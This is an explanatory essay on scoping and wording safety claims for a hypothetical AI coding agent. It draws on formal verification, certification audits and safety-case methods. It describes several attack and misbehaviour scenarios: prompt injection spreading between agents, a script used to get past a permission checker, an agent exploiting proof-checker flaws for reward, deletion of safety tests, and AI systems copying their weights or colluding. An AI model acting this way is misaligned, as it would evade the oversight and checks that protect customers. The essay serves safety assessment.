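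Defenders of lean-zip reply, correctly, that the proof did what it claimed. Both bugs were outside the proved code, as the blogger agrees, and the theorem will need no changes when developers repair the parser and the runtime. But a person who opens a malicious archive runs the parser and the runtime too. de Moura summarises the project on a slide by saying that an AI "proved the code correct", and people who read only that phrase could reasonably expect the program not to crash on a bad ZIP file. The theorem, which is also on the slide with its size limit, is a much better guide to what to expect.

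The clean fuzzing result may be due more to the language than to the proofs. Lean prevents many memory faults in any program written in it, proved or not, and the unproved parser had none of its own either. The blogger didn't fuzz an unproved Lean version for comparison. The proofs add a guarantee against wrong output, which the fuzzers would mostly have missed.

### Flaws in the proof tools

The heap overflow could harm someone who runs a Lean program, but unlike two other flaws that came to light in 2026, it didn't make Lean accept a false theorem.

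On July 25, someone published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, says that a simple rule for changing numbers always leads to 1. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted the proof. Three days later, another user traced the result to a bug in the kernel. The exploit used none of the usual shortcuts that would have warned a careful reader. De Moura recommends comparing independent kernels because disagreements between them expose bugs, but in this case the two agreed on an invalid proof.

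In September, the security company Trail of Bits produced a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean had two versions of a function for extracting part of a text. Given an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. By using both, the researchers could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction they could prove anything, including Fermat's theorem.

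The proof relied on an option that makes Lean trust its compiler, not on a kernel bug. Lean lists that option among the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

An honest programmer is unlikely to run into either flaw. The flaws matter more when the proof's author, whether a person or an AI system, wants it accepted even if the theorem is false. An AI agent whose training rewards accepted proofs might find such a flaw and use it. A customer who receives a proof from an untrusted source should therefore recheck it with a second kernel and read its list of assumptions, although the July exploit would have passed both checks.

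### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Earlier research found that bugs in verified software tend to occur at the edges of what the proofs cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each stores data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent when messages are lost or a computer crashes. The team read and tested the code for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

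| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client of Verdi could hide extra commands inside a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two bugs could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the complicated procedures that keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues had looked specifically for protocol bugs, and they report that even mature unverified systems have many. This is good evidence that verification works on the parts it covers. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* describes a similar result from 2011, when tests of the compiler CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

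One of the crashes did happen inside code generated from a verified function. If a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing what the computer had missed. The proof covered the function's return value but not its memory use.

To test IronFleet's specification, the team changed seven lines of the program to disable its protection against repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this protection. A customer whose application relied on it could still process a payment twice. The maker of the coding agent could plant a similar fault in its permission checker. If the maker deletes a safety condition from the code and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require that condition.

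Three prototypes are a small sample, and the team concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere. But it is right that developers of verified software should test the connecting code, specifications and scripts hardest. The faulty ones typically amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs relied on. The team's testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

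### Why an AI system is a larger step

All these bugs were in code that a person could read and repair. A language model also runs on readable code, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the model's responses depend on billions of weights learned in training. When the coding agent mistook the safety tests for clutter, no line of code was wrong. The same software could run a model that deletes the tests or one that keeps them, and a static analyser would find no fault in either case.

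Proving something about the weights directly is far beyond current tools. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion weights is much too large. Researchers could simplify the problem by assuming that computers calculate with exact numbers, but he points out that they don't, so the conclusions would be irrelevant. Even if a tool could handle the size, someone would still have to formally specify which files are clutter.

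Joining a model to ordinary software adds another difficulty, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has long argued that systems can fail even when every component does what its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The landing legs and the software each worked as designed, but unfolding the legs probably produced a brief signal that the software registered as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air.

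The coding agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it issues a command to delete everything in `/project/old`. The permission checker confirms that the folder is inside the project and permits the command. Before the tool layer runs it, a script the agent left running replaces the folder with a link to `/payroll`, and the tool layer deletes the payroll. The checker's decision was correct when it was made, and the tool layer ran a permitted command.

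De Moura is more optimistic about combining verified parts. In a passage quoted in regulator's forum thread, which has the same title as De Moura's essay, he writes that when each component has a proof against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". A commenter in the thread calls this a mistake. De Moura's claim is true for the properties in the shared specification, if those properties together imply the one the customer cares about. A specification that required folders to stay the same between the check and the deletion would rule out the payroll accident. But someone has to think of that requirement first, and engineers tend to overlook interactions between components because nobody is responsible for them.

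### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proof to play a much larger part in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof that the system will never violate the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will.

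Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but objects that this proposal only moves the problem. Someone now has to show that the world model is accurate enough, and he would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong. A short calculation supports him. The probability of harm can't exceed the probability of harm if the world model is adequate plus the probability that it isn't:

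P(harm) ≤ P(harm | adequate model) + P(inadequate model)

If the verifier proves that the risk within the world model is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the real-world risk is only guaranteed to be at most about 1%. Proving a limit a thousand times lower would hardly change that figure.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this. The world model only needs enough detail for the specification and the setting, and it can use worst-case assumptions where there is uncertainty. For example, although nobody can predict what a script written by the coding agent will do, a world model can include everything the operating system allows the script to do. A verifier can then prove that no script reaches the payroll folder. This also avoids the problem of the weights, since the proof holds whatever the AI model proposes. However, a system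 built on worst-case assumptions may have to block a lot of useful work.

The objections are harder to answer when the harm is physical or social. Hatfield-Dodds cites a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks that would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders reply that critics attack the most ambitious version of the proposal, and that a machine could instead prove that it will not make certain known pathogens. That is far more feasible, but it is a much smaller claim. Like the permission checker, the machine could apply its list perfectly even if the list is incomplete.

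Another objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Customers who use a model over the internet can't even see which version is running.

A third form of the proposal is to have AI write verified software and use that software in place of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports having AI write verified software, but he doubts that hand-specified programs can compete with machine learning at what it does best. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

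The case for proof is therefore convincing where the harm can be defined in terms of files, commands and network connections that the software can block. But nobody yet has a specification or a world model that would make a proof very useful for a claim that a model will not deceive its users or help to design a weapon.

### When agents write the software and the checks

The coding agent also writes software, and its maker has marked the insecure-code pathway as "not assessed". The easiest remedy would be to have the agent test the code it writes. Two studies published in October 2026 examined how far such checks can be trusted.

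Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared the tests an agent writes for its own program with tests by a separate verifier. They used three small web services, including one for documents and payments, each with ten written requirements. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each program and tests for it. A verifier then wrote tests without access to the builder's conversation, first from the requirements alone and later with the program in view. Sion and April measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected, and repeated the experiment five times. They had registered the main comparisons in advance.

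| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85% | 0 of 15 |
| The same model, starting afresh | 95% | 8 of 15 |
| A model from another company (GPT-5.5) | 85% | 0 of 15 |

The fresh verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults and worse on one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The builder tended to implement a subtle requirement correctly without testing it. For instance, the payment service has to recognise a repeated request even if the user has logged out and back in. The builder's program did this every time, but its tests never detected the planted faults in which the service tracked the login session instead of the user. The builder's tests would therefore still pass if a later change broke this behaviour. The fresh verifier detected these faults in 6 of 10 cases.

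When the verifier worked from the requirements alone, it also raised at least one open question about what they meant in 91% of runs, so a person can correct the specification before anyone relies on it.

The study provides less evidence about how often a verifier would stop a bad release, because all 15 of the builder's programs were correct. On one of the three services, the builder and the fresh verifier detected exactly the same faults. The weaker result for GPT-5.5 comes from a single pair of models, so it isn't evidence that diversity is useless. Sion and April cite an older experiment by John Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, so using a different supplier doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

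Their own testing software also had a bug. It ran every test without arguments, so tests that needed them failed on every program, including correct ones. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. The table's figures for wrongly blocked programs come from a corrected analysis. Before the correction, the fresh verifier had blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs.

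In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) found more faults of this kind in a healthcare platform in real use, which handled scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't review the code that her agents wrote, so she relied on tests, monitors, reviews by agents that started afresh, and trying out each change herself before approving it. The agents had no access to production data. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

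Her checks covered a lot. When Ferris and Bonilla compared them with 84 items from established security lists and US health-privacy rules, which nobody had consulted when building the checks, 69 items (82%) were covered. But several checks gave false reassurance:

- **Backups.** Monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- **A stopped audit.** One audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
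- **Missing results.** One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. With invented numbers, if 20 of 100 checks stop running and 78 of the other 80 pass, such a report gives 97.5%, although only 78% of the checks have passed.
- **A harmful repair.** A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

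The operator stopped trusting tests just because they passed, and deliberately recreated past failures to see whether the tests would detect them. This is the right habit for makers of AI agents too. The study covers only one operator and one platform, and she helped design the process she describes. It can't show whether her methods reduced the number of defects, but it does show that a check can stop working without anyone noticing, even when the person in charge is careful.

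A customer of the coding agent therefore shouldn't accept the agent's own tests as the only evidence that its code is safe to merge. A fresh reviewer would help, but the customer would need to plant some faults to find out how much. The customer would also need to make sure that the results list any checks that haven't run.

### What the analyser and the proof show about the coding agent

The static analysis found none of the fault patterns it checks for in the code the maker wrote for this release. This makes some attacks less likely, such as crashing the tool layer with a specially prepared file. The analysis doesn't cover the language model, outside libraries the maker didn't scan, the permission rules, or any code the agent writes for a customer.

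The proof shows that the permission checker permits a command only if the rules permit it, whatever the command and the rules. It assumes that the specification defines "permit" as the maker intended and that the compiler, runtime, hardware and proof checker work correctly.

The maker should also say whether it proved this about the code that customers run or about a simplified model of it. The developers of Cedar, a language Amazon uses for access rules, took the second approach. According to de Moura's slides, they proved properties of a model in Lean, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. The product is written in Rust. Every night the developers compare the two on about 100 million random tests, and they don't release a version unless the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date. The tests are strong evidence that the product matches the model,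 but the developers have proved nothing about the Rust code directly.

Much more has to be true before a customer is protected from, for example, the agent logging in with a borrowed password:

1. The rules forbid reading every place where the firm stores passwords.
2. The tool layer sends every command to the permission checker.
3. The command that runs is the one the checker examined, and its effects haven't changed in the meantime.
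4. The checker applies the rules correctly.
5. The compiler, runtime and hardware work as the proof assumes.
6. The agent can't obtain a password in some other way, such as from a customer's message.

The proof establishes only the fourth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six has an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is then about 89%, and proving the fourth raises it to about 90%. If the checker had been complicated, with only a 70% chance of being correct, the proof would have raised the total from 63% to 90%. A proof is therefore most valuable for the part most likely to be wrong. The maker should have asked which part that was before choosing what to verify, and for this agent it was probably the rules.

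The proof also covers only the version the maker verified, and the maker has since changed the checker to block the script trick the hired attackers used. The maker can't describe the checker its customers are using as formally verified until it extends the specification to cover scripts and proves the new version correct.

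## Wording the claim, its exclusions and its residual risks

The maker of the coding agent has chosen which risks to cover, set its conditions and collected some evidence. It now has to put this into a statement that a customer can read before buying. Security certifiers and auditors have written such statements for decades, and the maker can borrow several of their methods.

### Limits in certificates and audit reports

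Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. The manufacturer first writes a security target, which describes the exact product, the threats it should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. The product within those limits is called the "target of evaluation". A laboratory evaluates it, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

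Germany's federal office for information security, BSI (2015), certified an Infineon smartcard chip along with its firmware and some optional software libraries, all identified by version number. The evaluation excluded the operating system and applications that a card maker would add. The certificate was valid for five years, because attack methods improve, and only if card makers followed Infineon's guidance. BSI also noted that the evaluation did not cover how a card's software gets from its developer to the card maker, so they had to arrange secure delivery themselves.

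An assumption like this depends on a particular person doing something. The coding agent's permission checker can protect only the live servers on its list, so the claim should state that the customer must keep the list up to date.

Auditors use another standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance about anything other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions or privacy controls. The auditor's report has to identify the subject matter (what the auditor examined), the criteria for judging it and the level of assurance. It should also describe any significant inherent limitations, meaning those that more careful auditing would not remove, such as the possibility that a control that worked all last year may fail tomorrow.

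The level of assurance determines the wording. An auditor giving reasonable assurance concludes that the controls were effective in all material respects, while one giving limited assurance reports only that nothing came to light to suggest they weren't. An auditor who did very little work could truthfully report the latter, so the standard also requires a summary of the work. An AI developer who writes "our tests found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" is using the limited assurance wording, so readers need to know how much testing the developer did.

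Accountants write SOC 2 reports about service companies such as cloud hosts. A company can include a supplier's controls in the audit or carve them out. If it carves them out, the report must describe what the supplier does and which controls the company assumes the supplier has. The report also lists any controls that customers need to operate themselves.

The maker of the coding agent has in effect excluded malicious requests from its claim and left them to the model's supplier. A customer who cares about this risk therefore also needs the supplier's claim. If the supplier assumes that companies building on its model will filter malicious requests, nobody has promised to stop the ransomware, although each document looks reasonable on its own.

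### A certified chip that made weak keys

Infineon's chip later became a good example of how people can misread a certificate. In October 2017, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) disclosed a flaw in how many of the company's chips generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key pair has a private part, which the owner keeps secret, and a public part, which contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to work out.

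An attacker who had only the public part of a vulnerable 2048-bit key could compute the private part and forge the owner's signature. The computation would take about 141 years of processor time, spread over many rented computers, and cost $20,000 to $40,000. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, including some in electronic citizen documents, and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher.

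The flaw was in version 1.02.013 of Infineon's RSA library, according to CERT/CC's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017). That is the version in the 2015 certificate, which BSI issued at evaluation assurance level (EAL) 6 out of 7. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a post on the blog of the security company RSA, gave the chip's level as EAL 5+ and called this "a pretty extensive certification". But an EAL describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked a product against its security target, not how hard the product's keys are to break.

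A careful reader of the certification report would have found two warnings. BSI stated that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The report also had a table that put 2048-bit RSA at a security level above 100 bits, meaning an attacker would need about 2^100 steps, but a note limited this entry to the "modular exponentiation part", the arithmetic that uses a key. The table had no entry for RSA key generation, where the flaw was. At three billion cycles per second, the attack's 141 years of processor time is only about 2^64 cycles, tens of billions of times fewer than 2^100.

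The certificate may have covered key generation. The sec-certs project, which uses software to extract data from certification documents, counts 34 mentions of the Common Criteria requirement for key generation in the chip's security target, though some may only be cross-references. But the evaluators may have checked that the chip generated keys as specified without asking whether the specified method was secure. In that case, the certificate was accurate but didn't provide the assurance customers thought it did.

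Other certifiers also relied on the evaluation. sec-certs lists 21 other certification reports that refer to this one, so a reader of one of those could have had to follow two references to reach the note about modular exponentiation.

In January 2018, BSI (2018) certified the chip again, with a choice of the old library or a new one. BSI rated RSA key generation above 100 bits, but only for the new library. The old library, version 1.02.013, remained an option under the same certificate, at the same level. Infineon's guidance may have told developers not to generate keys with it, but a customer who asked only whether the chip was certified would have heard "yes" for either library. A sentence near the top of the 2015 report would have helped: "We rated how the chip uses RSA keys, not how it generates them."

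### Five types of claim and what readers need to check them

BSI at least published a report that readers could examine, whereas readers of AI safety claims often have less. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors to provide what a reviewer needs to check such claims. The rule would apply when authors use a result to argue that a model is safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release. For example, it would cover a refusal rate used to argue for release, but not one that is only reported.

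They distinguish five main types of claim:

| Type of claim | Example | What a reader needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Alignment improvement | Training reduced toxic replies by 80% | Training settings, reward model, evaluation software, original model | Reward model and evaluation software |
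| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with CBRN weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and the reason for it, range of tests | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and access for outsiders |

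Under the proposal, authors would list each claim in an inventory, with its scope, the material needed to check it and any uncertainty, such as differences between the tested model and the one in use. Some of the material is too dangerous to publish, so claims fall into three tiers. In the first, the material is public and the claim gets full weight. In the second, only confidential reviewers see the material, and the claim is strong but qualified. In the third, nobody outside can see it, and authors must weaken the claim. They may mention the result as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

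The third tier is the most useful for wording a claim. A developer that lets no outsider see its tests for chemical weapons risk could write "we ran these tests, and the results reassured us", but not "the model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent". The second statement may be true, but readers would have to trust the developer.

The proposal covers conference papers, but customers mostly read announcements and product pages. Reproducibility is also not enough by itself, because repeating the maker's flawed search of its command log would give the same clean result every time. Still, an outsider with access to the log might notice the flaw, which can't be seen from the result alone.

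### A template

The main sentence of a claim should make a falsifiable statement about an outcome. Buhl and colleagues also want the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim. Both are difficult if the developer words the claim before looking for evidence.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule for coding agents that helps with this. For each source of evidence, there is an independent list of the properties it can establish. A static analyser can't establish that software suits its intended use, for example, and a unit test can't establish that an authorised person approved a change. If Req(c) is the set of properties that claim c requires, the evidence is sufficient only if

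Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ [properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))]

The union runs over every passing piece of evidence e for the claim. Properties(e) is what e supposedly shows, and Cap(source(e)) is what that kind of source can show. One failed check also blocks the claim, so the maker can't quote only the test that passed.

By this rule, the proof of the permission checker establishes only one of the properties that the claim about borrowed passwords requires, so the maker must find evidence for the others or weaken the claim. Koch has not shown that the approach works better in production, and states this in a section called "Claim boundary" near the start of the paper, where readers will see it.

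A full claim needs ten entries:

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Property | What will or will not happen, and how confident the maker is |
| Risk class | The pathways the claim covers, with the cause of each |
| Severity threshold | The smallest harm that counts, and how to measure it |
| System and version | Everything inside the boundary, with version numbers |
| Setting | Who may use the system, for what and under which conditions, and who must maintain each condition |
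| Period | The first and last day, and the events that end the claim early |
| Evidence | Each result, what it supports, who produced it and who can check it |
| Exclusions | The pathways the maker considered and left out, with reasons |
| Risks not assessed | The pathways whose risk the maker does not know |
| Residual risk | What could still happen on the covered pathways, and who accepts it |

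### Rewriting the coding agent's claim

The maker started with this sentence: "The agent is safe, because its code passes static analysis and its permission checker is formally verified."

**Step 1: Replace "safe" with particular harms.**

"The agent will not seriously harm a customer by making a mistake on a live system, by obeying instructions hidden in a file, or by using a password nobody gave it. Serious harm means a single incident that costs one firm more than $100,000, including staff time for repairs, or exposes the personal data of any firm's users."

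A customer can now tell which accidents would prove the maker wrong. The maker has settled whether repairs count towards the $100,000. It has removed the static analysis and the proof from the main sentence because they support only a small part of the claim.

**Step 2: Add the system, the setting and the period.**

"This applies to release 4.2 with the permission rules as supplied, in jobs of up to four hours, from March 1 to August 31, 2027. The customer must keep the list of live servers up to date and approve only servers that outsiders cannot read."

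The last condition is new. An attacker could have the agent post the firm's passwords on an approved server. The passwords stay inside the firm if the customer's code store is private, but the attacker can read them if it is public. The maker could have excluded all leaks through approved servers, but this condition gives the customer more protection and is easy to check.

**Step 3: Weaken the claim to fit the evidence, and write down what is left.**

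The words "will not" are still too strong. Suppose the maker has retested the current permission checker, and it blocked all 300 varied commands that would have changed a live system. The maker can then be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than 1% of such commands. In the earlier test of 10,000 ordinary tasks, the model proposed 20 such commands. If it proposes them as often for customers, at most about one will get through per 50,000 tasks.

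A customer that gives the agent 1,000 tasks a week would reach 50,000 in less than a year, so the maker should tell this customer to expect up to one unintended change to a live system per year. Some changes would be harmless, but others might wipe a database. If the customer finds this unacceptable, the maker can test 2,995 commands instead of 300. If the checker blocks them all, the figure falls to about one change every ten years.

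The maker can't calculate a rate for attacks, so it reports what the hired attackers tried. The finished claim might look like this:

| Entry | Claim for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Property | At most about one task in 50,000 will change a live system by mistake, based on a checker miss rate below 1% (95% confidence). Two experienced attackers could not make the agent leak data to outsiders or use a stored password in ten working days each. |
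| Risk class | Mistakes in production; injected instructions (misuse); borrowed passwords (misalignment or mistake) |
| Severity threshold | One incident that costs one firm more than $100,000, including repairs, or exposes any firm's user data. The mistake rate also counts smaller incidents. |
| System and version | Release 4.2, with the model, tools and rules in the published inventory and no memory between sessions |
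| Setting | Firms that employ engineers; jobs of up to four hours; access to the project's code store only. The customer maintains the server lists. |
| Period | March 1 to August 31, 2027, or until the maker announces a new release, a way past the checker or any other trigger on its published list |
| Evidence | 10,000 ordinary tasks, 300 dangerous commands and 20 attacker-days, all run or paid for by the maker. Customers' security staff can inspect the results in confidence. The formal proof covers an earlier version of the checker. |
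| Exclusions | Deleted files inside the project, which only the engineer can catch; malicious requests, which the model's supplier trains it to refuse; passwords that staff paste into messages |
| Risks not assessed | Security flaws in the code the agent writes; unintended goals; engineers who stop reading changes |
| Residual risk | Up to one mistaken change to a live system a year at 1,000 tasks a week, and attacks that the hired attackers did not find. The customer's head of engineering accepts these in writing or does not deploy the agent. |

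The head of engineering's signature should apply only to this release and expire with the claim. Koch requires the same of approvals, because an authentic signature may refer to an earlier version. The head of engineering can accept the loss of a day's orders on behalf of the firm, but cannot accept the risk of a data leak on behalf of the users whose data might leak, because they have not agreed to it.

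### Long exclusions and short headlines

The finished claim covers three of the eight pathways on the maker's list, and a critic could call it a disclaimer. The maker sells a coding agent but hasn't assessed whether the code it writes is secure. The critic could say that when a customer gets hacked, the maker will point to the table and blame the customer for not reading it.

The maker can reply that removing the entry wouldn't make the code more secure. Customers who know about the gap can have someone else review the agent's code. Otherwise, they will probably assume that the maker has reviewed it. The entry also records that the maker knew about the risk, so the maker can't claim ignorance later. But this reply works only if customers can do something about the excluded risk. If the maker required them to ensure that downloaded files contain no hidden instructions, the critic would be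 right, because nobody knows how to do that reliably.

Another objection is that few people will read ten entries, and that most will see "tested against password theft" in an advertisement and assume the agent is secure. The chip example supports this objection, since the important limit was in a table more than 20 pages into a 46-page report. BSI does require companies that advertise a certificate to refer to the report and give it to their customers, along with the security target and the user guidance, which helps the customers who read them.

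A better remedy is for the headline to include the exclusion that would most surprise a customer. For the coding agent, the headline could be: "Tested against database mistakes and password theft. We have not assessed the security of the code it writes." The sales team will dislike the second sentence, but without it many customers would think the tests also covered the security of the code.

One way to tell a narrow but useful claim from an evasive one, which only looks like a commitment, is to ask what would prove the claim false. If a customer sends 300 new dangerous commands to the checker and 15 get through, the maker's claim is wrong. But no accident could disprove "the agent is safe when used responsibly", because the maker could always call the use irresponsible.

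A claim can pass that test and still leave out every risk that matters, so the customer should also compare it with real incidents. Suppose firms with similar agents had 40 serious incidents last year. A claim that would have covered 30 of them is narrow but valuable. If it would have covered only two, the maker has probably chosen the risks that were easiest to test.

The customer should also check whether an exclusion leaves an easy way around the claim. When the hired attackers hid a forbidden command in a script, the maker fixed the checker. The maker could have avoided that work by adding "commands inside scripts" to the exclusions. The claim would still have been true, but the customer would have had almost no protection, because the agent can put any command in a script.

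## Joining several limited claims into one release decision

The finished claim for the coding agent covers three of the eight pathways, so a customer will need other claims before deciding whether to use it. The model's supplier may claim that the model refuses to write malware. The customer might also buy a scanner for security flaws in the agent's code, and the scanner will come with its own claim. All of these claims could be true and the system could still be unsafe.

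Suppose the scanner finds 90% of common flaws, provided it can send the code to its maker's server. The claim about the coding agent holds only if the customer approves no server that outsiders can read. The scanner's maker is an outsider, so the customer can't meet both conditions. Neither claim is wrong, and the customer will notice the conflict only by reading them together.

### Each part alone, then the parts together

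*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for assessing a large collection of AI systems. It uses the term "macrosystem" for everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, other software, the people who review flagged outputs and the procedures for responding to problems. The developer describes the macrosystem and its setting, then lists the unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. The developer also has to justify any assumptions that don't depend on how the AI behaves, for example that thieves can't steal the weights without an AI system's help.

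The developer then divides the macrosystem into subsystems, such as an agent together with the software that monitors it. The developer argues first that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

For the first argument, the total risk can be estimated as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where each of n subsystems has an independent probability p of causing the outcome. With 1,000 subsystems and p at 0.01%, the risk is about 9.5%. Clymer and colleagues consider this formula too simple, partly because it leaves out how the developer responds to a failed attempt. A company that caught an agent trying to copy its own weights would probably watch all similar agents more closely.

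In their simplest example, the company shuts down all its AI systems the first time it catches a serious attempt, and keeps them off until someone has reapproved the safety case. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If the attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds or the company catches one, the probability of a catastrophe is

P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

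Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, the company catches 49%, and the other half fail unnoticed. The formula gives 1/50, or 2%, and more attempts can't raise it. If the chance that any system makes a serious attempt at all is 10%, the overall risk is 0.2%. If the company never reacted, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%.

The attempts may not be independent, because an AI system could learn from an unnoticed failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing the system some failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

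The formula also depends on the company stopping its systems. The maker of the coding agent has promised to suspend its claim for every customer on the day anyone finds a way past the permission checker. This promise falls short of the shutdown policy because suspending a claim doesn't switch anything off. An attacker can keep trying until the customers stop using the agents.

The developer needs the second argument, about interactions, because a shutdown comes too late if many systems act at once. A hundred simultaneous attempts would again have a 63% chance of at least one success. Clymer and colleagues also consider AI systems that threaten to stop running a power grid, and systems that pool their knowledge to develop a weapon none of them could develop alone. For each strategy, the developer estimates whether the systems could carry it out and whether they would try. For instance, it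 could measure how much the systems' weapons research improves as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

Assessing how subsystems interact is much harder than assessing one subsystem. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to train a thousand AI systems to try to seize control of a mock company, and that their list of strategies is incomplete. The argument about interactions will therefore probably be weaker than the argument about individual subsystems.

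Interactions also matter for much less capable systems. Suppose a firm runs two agents. One can read customer records but has no external connection, and the other can publish web pages but can't read the records. Each is reasonably safe alone. If they share a folder, an injected instruction could make the first agent copy the records there and the second publish them.

An agent that obeys a hidden instruction might also spread it by copying it into the code it writes, where another agent reads it and does the same. Clymer and colleagues discuss "infectious jailbreaks" of this kind. The defences they list include monitoring what AI systems send each other, isolating affected systems, and making sure that different systems have different weaknesses. The maker of the coding agent can't claim that last defence, because every customer runs release 4.2 and a trick that works on one agent will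 probably work on all of them.

### Adding up the risks

If a developer has an upper bound on the probability of serious harm from each risk class, the probability of any serious harm is at most the sum of the bounds:

P(any harm) ≤ P(class 1) + P(class 2) + … + P(class k)

Bounds of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% therefore give a total of at most 0.8%, whether or not the classes are independent. If they were independent, the exact figure would be 0.798%, so the sum is only slightly higher when the risks are small. But all the bounds must use the same system, setting, period and severity threshold. The developer can't add 0.1% per month to 0.2% per year without converting one first.

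Each bound may also be wrong. If each of the three holds with 95% confidence, the developer can be only 85% confident that all of them hold, because the three 5% chances of error can add up. For 95% confidence in the total, each bound needs to hold with about 98.3% confidence. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% then takes 408 trials without a failure, instead of 299.

If a class of risk hasn't been assessed, the only bound on it is 100%, so adding up the classes gives no useful bound on the total. The decision-maker can still work out how small the unassessed risk would have to be. If the firm will accept a total of 1% and the assessed classes add up to 0.8%, the unassessed class must contribute no more than 0.2%. If that class is insecure code that nobody has reviewed, the firm can ask its security engineers whether they would believe a figure that low.

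The total also depends on whether a customer or the maker is deciding. A customer that gives the coding agent 1,000 tasks a week should expect up to about one mistaken change to a live system per year, but a maker with 1,000 such customers should expect up to about 1,000. Even if each mistaken change causes far less loss than the claim's threshold, the maker needs a limit on total losses as well as one on each incident.

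### Protections that share a fault

Developers often rely on several protections against the same risk, as OpenAI does with containment, alignment and monitoring. They then need to know the probability that all the protections fail at once, which is easy to underestimate.

Suppose the coding agent has three protections against injected instructions: a filter that checks downloaded files, the permission checker, and a monitor that can stop the agent. Each fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail against 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of attacks.

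Now suppose all three protections use the same software library to decode text, and 2% of attacks use an encoding the library handles wrongly. All three fail against those attacks. Independent failures add only about 0.05 percentage points, so the combined failure rate is about 2%, 20 times the original estimate.

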